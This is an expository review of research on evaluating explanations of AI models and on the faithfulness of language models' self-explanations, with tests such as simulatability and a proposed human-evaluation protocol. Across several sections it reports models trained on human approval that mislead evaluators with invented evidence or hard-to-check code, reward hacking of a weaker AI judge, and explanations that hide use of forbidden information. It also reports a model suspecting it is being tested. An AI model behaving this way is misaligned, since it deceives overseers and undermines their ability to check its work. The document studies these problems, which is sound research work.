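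*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that outside checks are hardest to find where the explanations would be most valuable, for example when they indicate that Claude suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get around this by comparing tests with real use, making test prompts more realistic, and pushing Claude's internal state towards or away from suspicion of being tested. The explanations mentioned testing more or less often, as predicted. But a state that registered only that a prompt looked artificial would probably have changed in the same way. To distinguish that state from suspicion of being tested, researchers would need prompts that look artificial but that Claude has good reason to think are real.

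## What happens when explanations are chosen by human approval

If a developer keeps only the kinds of explanation that evaluators accept, an evaluator who accepts a false one affects what everyone sees afterwards. Suppose a lender tries 16 ways of explaining its rejections and keeps the one that applicants rate highest. That one will tend to have whatever raised the ratings, which could be an accurate account of the model, a polite tone or a reason that applicants already expected. The lender can therefore mislead applicants without anyone intending to.

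The same thing can happen when researchers decide which methods to build on, or when a company trains a language model on people's ratings of its answers.

### Publication bias and mistaken users

Herman described in 2017 how researchers often design a method to produce simple explanations, because simplicity is easy to measure, and then test the method on people. But people's trust depends on much more than simplicity, so the test rewards qualities the researchers didn't choose or measure.

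One of these qualities is agreement with the evaluator's idea of the task, which may be wrong. Suppose loan officers wrongly believe that frequent job changes predict default, and the lender's model ignores job changes. The officers will probably prefer an explanation that mentions job changes to one that leaves them out. Herman argues that, past a certain point, an explanation scores better on the usual tests by resembling the user's mistaken idea of the task, even if it becomes more complex or less faithful.

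Publication bias makes this worse. If journals and conferences publish only the methods with the best scores, other researchers will copy those methods, including the features that appealed to people's biases. Herman thinks fields such as machine translation can tolerate this better because they define success as matching what a person would do.

Herman's paper is an argument and has no data on whether published methods have become less faithful. The argument applies only where human ratings decide which methods succeed, and many researchers also use numerical tests.

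### A model of selection

A simple model shows when selection by ratings makes explanations less faithful. The numbers are only an illustration. Let F be an explanation's faithfulness and P its appeal, each measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed. The rating is:

R = 0.6F + 0.8P

If the correlation between F and P is ρ, and the chosen explanation's rating is k standard deviations above average, the expected gains are:

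- Faithfulness: k(0.6 + 0.8ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ)
- Appeal: k(0.8 + 0.6ρ) / √(1 + 0.96ρ)

For the best of 16 explanations, k is about 1.77 on average.

| Correlation between faithfulness and appeal | Gain in faithfulness | Gain in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 1.60 |
| 0 | 1.06 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| −0.75 | 0 | 1.17 |
| −0.9 | −0.57 | 1.25 |

If faithfulness and appeal are independent, selecting explanations by rating improves both. The gain in faithfulness disappears when the correlation between them is −0.75, and at more negative correlations the selected explanation is less faithful than one picked at random. Its rating is still 1.77 standard deviations above average in every row, so the lender couldn't tell from the ratings which correlation applied.

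Human approval of explanations is likely to correlate negatively with their accuracy when the model's true reasons look bad. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study, the bail model used race and gender, and the explanations that left them out won far more trust. When a model's reasons are sensible, a faithful explanation can also be appealing.

The weight of 0.6 on faithfulness is probably too high. Evaluators usually can't see what the model did, so faithfulness may affect their ratings only through its correlation with appeal. If we set that weight to zero, the expected gain in faithfulness is 1.77ρ. Selection then leaves expected faithfulness unchanged when faithfulness and appeal are independent, and lowers it when they are negatively correlated.

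### What people preferred and what helped them

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether people prefer the explanations that help them most. Sixty-five participants looked at photographs of meals and judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, recommended an answer and explained it. In one half of the study, the explanation showed four photographs of meals the AI considered similar, and in the other half, it listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

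| | Example photographs | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients, but they caught more AI errors when they saw example photographs (p = .01). Each question had only two possible answers, so signal detection measures can be calculated from the results. Listing ingredients made people readier to agree with the AI (criterion c = −0.46, versus −0.22 with photographs) and seemingly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones (sensitivity d' of about 0.83, versus 1.10).

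Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs because the AI was usually right. If the AI had been wrong half the time and people had responded the same way, they would have scored 70.5% with photographs and 64.5% with ingredients. Choosing the design people preferred would therefore have done little harm with this AI, but more with a less accurate one.

Preferences also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer instead of giving their own, and 62% preferred the photographs. Their predictions were equally accurate with both designs. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, whereas people making their own decisions can ignore a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. They repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

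Other ratings could also lead developers to pick the wrong explanations. A company that followed the helpfulness ratings in Palod and colleagues' exam-problem experiment would drop the model's own reasoning traces and keep one-sided explanations that a different model wrote.

### Training language models on approval

Many companies train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's responses, a second program called a reward model learns to predict those judgments, and training makes highly scored responses more likely. This training is much stronger selection than picking the best of 16 responses.

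*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's ability to spot errors. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted.

| Task and source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
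|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, and evaluators didn't seem to be trying less hard. Wen and colleagues found that the trained story model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote incorrect programs that were harder to read but passed the tests evaluators devised.

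There is now good reason to doubt that the training behind these results was ordinary, though they became a standard example of ordinary training teaching models to mislead people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the stories, so they couldn't check whether an argument was true. During training, the story model saw only the opening of each story, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The programming task had a milder version of the same problem.

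Chandna and colleagues repeated the second story experiment with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen as rewards rose. When they cut the stories again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy still didn't fall as rewards rose. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result. They reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the tests on people. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

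The original study is now weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but it is still useful evidence about training a model on the judgments of someone who can't check its answers. People who judge whether an explanation is faithful usually can't check that either.

A judge can also fail when it has all the relevant text. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker AI judge. The model's rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

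### Selection by a judge who can't see the model's reasons

These experiments measured whether answers were right. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) instead tested whether selection affects faithfulness. They gave a small Llama model algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told it not to use the solution. In a second task, the model had to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence about someone's profession without relying on stereotypes. A reward model then picked the best of 16 responses.

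| | Without selection | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra: right answers | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Algebra: responses that mention using the solution | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Pronouns: stereotyped answers | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Pronouns: responses that mention the stereotype | 23.3% | 30.3% |

On both tasks, giving the reward model more responses to choose from raised the share of responses that didn't mention using the forbidden information but gave the right or stereotyped answer only when it was available. This is more direct evidence that selection favoured hidden use of the solution than the rise in right answers, which isn't enough by itself because picking the best of 16 also produces more right answers when the solution isn't there.

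Ferreira and colleagues also trained the model on the reward models' choices, with less consistent results. With one reward model, the share of unfaithful explanations on the pronoun task rose from 13.7% to 20.8%, but with another it fell slightly, to 13.2%. The effect therefore depends on the preferences of the reward model used.

The researchers then gave the judge evidence about what the model had done. If removing the forbidden information changed the model's answer, they added a sentence to the response stating that the model had used it. The more effective version of this method closed 41% of the gap between results with and without the forbidden information on the algebra task, and 71% on the pronoun task. The method works only if researchers know which information to remove, but the results show that selection can favour faithful explanations if the judge has some evidence of faithfulness.

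Training can also target faithfulness directly. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one-word explanations built with a feature attribution method. The models' explanations generally became more faithful, with some evidence of improvement on tasks outside the training data. The study used simple classification tasks, so the result may not extend to long explanations.

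### Why self-explanations are plausible by default

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that language models' explanations of their own answers are plausible by default, even before people rate them, because the models learn from trillions of tokens of human writing. A model that has learned how people justify medical diagnoses can produce a similar justification regardless of how it reached its own answer. RLHF then rewards responses that seem coherent to evaluators, which Agarwal and colleagues say effectively rewards plausibility. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models tend to agree with their users, so their explanations are likely to fit what users already believe.

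Researchers' tests can reinforce this because most of them measure plausibility. Agarwal and colleagues mention a study by Yanda Chen and colleagues suggesting that making explanations more plausible may not help people predict what a model will do.

Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels, but its prediction relies on the number of days since the patient's last appointment. A doctor sees medically sensible reasons and accepts the prediction without checking further.

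Plausibility is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, but it doesn't follow that self-explanations are usually false. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that other models predicted a model's behaviour more accurately when they had its self-explanations, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that had been wrong without them. Human writing contains many true accounts of how to solve problems, and a model may sometimes use the method it describes.

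Agarwal and colleagues also think that some uses call for plausibility more than faithfulness. A student who asks for the value of 5! needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, even if the model produced the answer from memory. That seems right, but the student wants an explanation of factorials, not of the model. The explanation still has to be mathematically correct, because a merely convincing one could teach them a mistake.

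### What approval is good for

People can't use an explanation they don't understand, and their approval partly reflects whether they understand it. Marusich and colleagues describe a study by Martens and colleagues in which language models turned SHAP values into short narratives. General users found the narratives more convincing than the SHAP values alone in 93% of cases, and their measured understanding of the model's reasoning also tended to improve greatly, so choosing explanations by approval would have worked well there.

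Approval also gives some information about quality. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) found that people gave higher ratings to reasoning traces that led different models to consistent answers, although it compared only four combinations of models. In the programming task used by Wen and colleagues, evaluators' judgments correlated at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. The judgments therefore account for about a quarter of the variation in correctness, which makes them useful if nothing better is available.

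Human approval can become less informative once a model is trained to maximize it. After RLHF, evaluators' error rate in judging programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, close to guessing. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, while empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements became more common. It is therefore probably safer to use ratings to compare a few explanations than to make them the target of long training.

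### Building the explanation first and simplifying it second

Herman's main remedy is to separate faithfulness from appeal. Researchers first build the most faithful explanation they can in a readable form, such as a decision tree, and score it by how closely it matches the model. They then adapt it to readers, for example by shortening the tree, and human ratings can influence only this second step.

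This lets researchers see how much simplifying an explanation weakens its match with the model, provided that they measure the match again after the second step. If the full tree agrees with a lender's model on 98% of applications and the shorter one on 90%, the lender knows that simplification reduced agreement by 8 percentage points.

A variant of the earlier illustration shows how much this could help. Suppose evaluators can't detect faithfulness, and it is unrelated to appeal. Choosing the most appealing of 16 explanations then has an expected gain of 1.77 in appeal and none in faithfulness. If researchers first keep the eight most faithful and evaluators choose the most appealing of those, the expected gains are 1.42 in appeal and 0.76 in faithfulness. The gain in faithfulness is larger than the loss in appeal, but this assumes a perfect test of faithfulness. If the test's correlation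 with true faithfulness is 0.5, the gain in faithfulness falls to 0.38.

The main weakness of the first step is the test. Matching a model's predictions isn't enough, because Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of the bail model also matched its predictions.

Herman's other proposal is to add people's expectations explicitly to the formula that researchers optimise. One term would penalise an explanation for departing from what the user expects, weighted from 0 to 1 by how strongly the user trusts their own judgment. Researchers could then see how much they were giving up to satisfy users. But people's beliefs are expensive to collect, and Herman acknowledges that any bias missing from the formula would still affect the results.

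Today, the second step is often a language model that turns SHAP values into prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues support this use, but warn that the prose can leave out causes or invent them. Results so far vary. The clinical system in *NEURON* (2026) produced narratives that covered 94% of the total SHAP weight. They scored 0.807 on criteria meant to reflect human needs, compared with 0.558 for the SHAP values alone. However, a factor counts as covered if the narrative merely mentions it, so a narrative with high coverage could still get the direction of an effect wrong.

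*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) gives an example from lending. The narrative attributed a borrower's high risk partly to age, income and the plan to spend the loan on a business venture, but according to the attribution scores, all three lowered the predicted risk. It also left out the size of the loan, which raised the predicted risk greatly according to the same scores. This single case doesn't show how often such errors occur, but Van den Bulck and colleagues found that such reversals were far more common with some language models than with others.

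An automatic check can catch many of these errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts each factor's value, direction and rank from the narrative, and the system compares them with the SHAP table and reports any mismatch. People could then choose among the narratives that pass. But the check can't detect errors in the SHAP values themselves. If those values wrongly attribute a postcode's effect to income, the applicant will still read that their income was too low, even in a narrative that passes every check.

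## Tests of an explanation that do not depend on its appeal

A good test can show that an explanation is false even when people find it convincing. Suppose a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation cites low income. Asking people whether the explanation is convincing won't reveal the error, but giving the model the same application with a higher income will, because the model still rejects it.

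### Predicting what the model will do

The best-developed test of this kind measures simulatability, which is how well an observer with the explanation can predict the model's behaviour. The observer can be a person or another model. A typical test has four steps:

1. The observer sees an input and the model's output.
2. The observer predicts the model's output on new inputs, usually altered versions of the original.
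3. The observer reads the explanation of the original output and predicts again.
4. The researchers run the model on the new inputs and count the correct predictions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* scores the explanation by the difference it makes:

- Gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it
- Normalised gain = gain / (1 − accuracy without it)

The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers.

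Suppose the lender's model rejects everyone from one postcode and approves everyone else. It has rejected a low-income applicant from that postcode. An observer predicts its decisions on ten altered versions of the application. Without an explanation, the observer guesses that the decision will change only if both the income and the postcode change.

| Change to the application | Cases | Model's decision | Correct without explanation | Correct with "income" | Correct with "postcode" |
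|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 3 | Reject | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Different postcode | 3 | Approve | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | Approve | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the applicant's age | 2 | Reject | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | | 7 | 4 | 10 |

The true explanation has a gain of 0.3 and a normalised gain of 1, while the false one, however sensible it sounds, has gains of −0.3 and −1. An empty explanation, such as "you did not meet our lending criteria", would leave the observer at seven correct predictions, so its gain would be zero.

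Only the first six cases distinguish the three explanations. If the researchers had used only the last four, all three would have scored the same, so the result depends heavily on the choice of new inputs.

### Whether ratings predict performance

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared this kind of test with people's ratings of the explanations. They tested five explanation methods, including LIME, with 32 undergraduates, using one model that classified film reviews and another that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

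In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, the model's output and an altered input, then predicted the model's output for the altered one. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples, then predicted the model's outputs on new inputs. Students made each set of predictions twice, before and after seeing explanations.

The design closed off several ways to score well without understanding the model:

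- The explanations never concerned the test inputs, so they couldn't give away the answers.
- The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students gained nothing by predicting the right answer every time.
- Half of the altered inputs changed the model's output, so always repeating the original output didn't work either.
- Students had to make a prediction every time, so a method gained no advantage from covering only a few easy cases.

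LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (p = .014). A method that compares the input with a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (p = .032). None of the other 18 comparisons was statistically significant. With 20 comparisons, chance alone could easily have produced one of the two positive results.

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". An explanation that combined several methods was among the highest rated but changed accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

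In the counterfactual test, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in correct predictions for reviews, and between −2.6 and 5.3 for the income data. Ratings therefore did not reliably predict whether students were correct, but the study was too small to rule out a useful relationship. The analysis also compared ratings with students' accuracy after they saw the explanation, not with how much their accuracy had improved.

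In the forward test, some students found it hard to remember what they had learned from the examples. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reduced this problem by alternating between learning and testing.

### Precision and plausibility

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to language models' explanations of their own answers. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 said yes and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 said no. The explanation was factually sound but would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers a closely related question.

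For each explanation, language models wrote related questions, and people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers dropped questions with no implied answer and calculated two scores from the rest:

- Precision = the share of questions on which the implied answer matches the model's answer
- Generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of questions

"All birds can fly" is a general explanation because it implies answers about eagles, penguins and many other birds. It is imprecise if the model answers that penguins can't fly.

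On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues also checked that bad explanations would score lower. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

Other people rated the explanations for plausibility. Their ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012, or 0.021 when calculated from ranks). The raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.388 (0.376 from ranks), so inconsistent ratings don't explain the weak correlation with precision. The researchers conclude that training models on human approval may not make their explanations more precise.

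This is the most direct evidence that plausible self-explanations are no better than less plausible ones at conveying what a model will do, but it has three limits. The researchers compared four explanations of the same question, so the result doesn't show whether plausibility is informative across different questions. They also computed each precision score from only about six questions, which adds noise. Finally, precision doesn't show how much an explanation improved readers' predictions, because nobody measured what readers would have predicted without it.

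### Tasks with many possible outputs

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each explanation into small claims because nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. If a model explains that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotations, an annotator checks whether the model's summary of another article includes them. Precision is the share of these expected items that appear.

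GPT-4 Turbo's precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The researchers propose that the test suits tasks that rely on a general skill better than those that depend on specific knowledge. An explanation of how to summarise applies to almost any article, while a single symptom can change medical advice.

The high scores for news may overstate how much the explanations helped. Nearly any competent summary mentions the key event, so an observer could predict that without an explanation. The study did not subtract such predictions from the scores.

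### Why two studies from 2026 disagree

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers help observers predict their answers to new inputs. It covered 18 models, which made yes-or-no judgments about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The new inputs were mostly real profiles that differed from the original in at most two features. Five models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. They predicted every model's answers better with the self-explanations than without them, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%.

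An average gain can hide bad failures. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The study calls an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 7% of cases for frontier models and up to 15% for the smallest ones.

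Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported less encouraging results in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026). They built an automated system that finds unexpected behaviour in language models' responses and edits the prompt to investigate the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but the code didn't use them as a maximum and minimum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30 responses.

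Observers read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit would change the model's behaviour. Self-explanations from two ordinary Qwen models didn't improve their predictions. Karvonen and colleagues then used the system's findings to train both models to explain their own behaviour. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate. Strong observers could already predict well from the conversation, and the new explanations gave confident, specific causes that were often wrong.

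| | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour explained | Yes-or-no judgments about short profiles | Unexpected behaviour on open-ended prompts |
| New inputs | Mostly real profiles with one or two differences | Edits that test a suspected cause |
| Observer's prediction | The model's answer | Whether an edit changes how often the behaviour occurs |
| Observers | Five models below the state of the art | Five models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8 |
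| Ordinary self-explanations | Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 points | No gain |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference in tasks may explain the conflict, which seems likely. A profile has a handful of features, so an explanation that mentions age greatly narrows the possible causes, whereas in a long conversation almost any phrase could be the cause. The system also searched for unexpected behaviour. A model that gives ordinary human reasons for its answers is easier to predict when it behaves as those reasons suggest, and in these cases it often didn't.

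In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the researchers also replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%, so about nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could supply. The self-explanations may still be faithful, since different models may rely on the same features, but the result suggests that a sensible account of the answer is often enough to help on these tasks.

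Karvonen and colleagues also gave an observer three tools that read a model's internal state, including natural language autoencoders, but none improved the observer's predictions. The autoencoders' descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

### People as observers

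Those two studies used language models as observers, and the evidence from people is weaker. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing each question a second time.

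Accuracy also depended on how the question had been altered, rising by 6 points when the researchers had added background facts and falling by 2 points when GPT-3.5 had rewritten it. Hong and Roth describe cases in which people abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer. One explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would judge police officers to be dangerous.

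In the same study, explanations helped language models far more, by about 15 points for a strong observer and 30 for a weak one. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, but in that study the task was to judge what an explanation implied. Researchers should therefore compare model observers with people on the same task before using them as substitutes.

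### Training models to pass the test

If simulatability is a useful measure, developers could train models to improve it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded reasoning traces that helped an observer predict the model's answers. Some questions contained a planted cue, such as a professor's supposed opinion. A good trace mentioned the cue's influence when, and only when, removing the cue would change the answer.

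Training raised the observer's score on planted cues by 35 points, but raised its accuracy on more varied questions by only 2 points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues that pointed away from an answer instead of toward it. A model can evidently learn to report one kind of influence without becoming much better at explaining itself in general, so a high score on planted cues is weak evidence about the accuracy of its other explanations.

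Hase and Potts also separate explanations that are actively helpful, because they correct a wrong prediction, from those that are actively harmful, because they make a right one wrong. Reporting both is more informative than reporting the gain alone, because a gain of 5 points could mean that explanations corrected 5 predictions in 100 and made none wrong, or corrected 20 and made 15 wrong.

### What prediction tests can miss

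Chen and colleagues told observers to use their own knowledge wherever an explanation left a gap, so the scores in their study depend partly on how closely the observer's knowledge matches what the model has learned. In their example, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. A person who knows that pigs are omnivores will expect the model to answer that pigs can use them. If the model has wrongly learned that pigs eat only plants, it may answer no without contradicting its explanation.

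An explanation can also leak the answer, mainly in tests where observers predict the output it explains. In an example from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a model chooses "exhaustion" as the danger for marathon runners who push themselves too hard, and explains that they are "likely to be exhausted". An observer can predict the model's choice by matching "exhausted" to "exhaustion".

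Hase and colleagues don't treat leakage as a fault, since they estimate that 85% to 97% of human explanations in their two datasets leak the answer. They instead divide explanations according to whether an observer can predict the output from the explanation alone, and give both groups equal weight:

Adjusted score = (gain for leaking explanations + gain for non-leaking explanations) / 2

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the model's answer and have an average gain of 0.4 in observers' prediction accuracy, while the other ten have an average gain of −0.1. The ordinary average is 0.35, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is 0.15. Testing observers on new inputs avoids much of the leakage problem, provided that they can't succeed by repeating the original answer.

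The most important limit of these tests is that an explanation can predict a model's behaviour without describing its mechanism. Lakkaraju and Bastani's misleading explanations of the bail model, for example, would fail clearly only on defendants for whom the acceptable features no longer correlated with the forbidden ones. Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are claims about behaviour, not internal computation.

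Some tests of faithfulness do not rely on human judgment of the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg describe erasure, in which researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as most important and check whether the model's output changes. Deleting the words marked as least important should leave the output unchanged.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that such tests work well for language models. A model may still classify a review as negative after researchers remove every word that expresses an opinion. It may also change its answer because of a missing comma, or give different answers to the same prompt.

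Randomness in a model's answers also limits scores on prediction tests, but it doesn't explain most of the shortfall. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimated that an observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of 78%. The model's explanations produced a gain of 36%.

### Faithfulness or usefulness

Researchers disagree about what these tests should measure. Jacovi and Goldberg put faithfulness first, and they don't count human approval or better human decisions as evidence of it. In their hypothetical example, even a random highlighter could improve people's decisions.

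Simulatability fits most of this position because observers make predictions, which can turn out wrong, rather than rating the explanation. But using predictions as evidence about reasoning requires assuming that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg identify but do not defend.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want more attention to actionability, which is whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and act effectively. They argue that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible. At the extreme, a model's full list of weights is perfectly faithful but useless to nearly everyone. They suggest experiments that compare people's accuracy, workload and harmful errors with and without explanations. They describe actionability as "a necessary complement" to faithfulness rather than a replacement for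 it.

The main disagreement is whether a useful explanation can count as a success even if it may not be faithful to the model. It can when people only weigh it as an argument about the case, but not when they rely on it as an account of the model. For example, an applicant who reads that another £2,000 of income would secure approval needs that to be true of the model.

### A protocol for human evaluation

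The following protocol combines these controls with those from earlier experiments:

1. Decide what people will use the explanation for. If they need to anticipate the model, measure their predictions. If they need to judge its answers, count acceptances of right and wrong answers separately and report sensitivity (d') and criterion (c).
2. Choose new inputs on which the explanation and its most appealing rival imply different outputs. Run the model several times on each input to measure how consistent it is.
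3. Include equal numbers of right and wrong model answers, and equal numbers of altered inputs that do and don't change the output.
4. Randomly assign people to see no explanation, a placebic explanation, a real explanation from another case, or the matching explanation. Add a group that sees a convincing explanation known to be false.
5. Require a prediction or decision on every input, and let people consult the explanation so that the test doesn't measure memory.
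6. Record confidence and ratings after each response, but keep them out of the explanation's score.
7. Report how many responses the explanation corrected and how many it spoiled, as well as the average gain, for each group of evaluators.
8. Test faithfulness separately by changing what the explanation identifies as the cause. For claims about a network's internal workings, change the relevant part of the network and compare the result with an untrained network.

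If people do as well with the false explanation as with the matching one, the experiment provides no evidence that the matching explanation is accurate. The researchers then need harder inputs or a different test.
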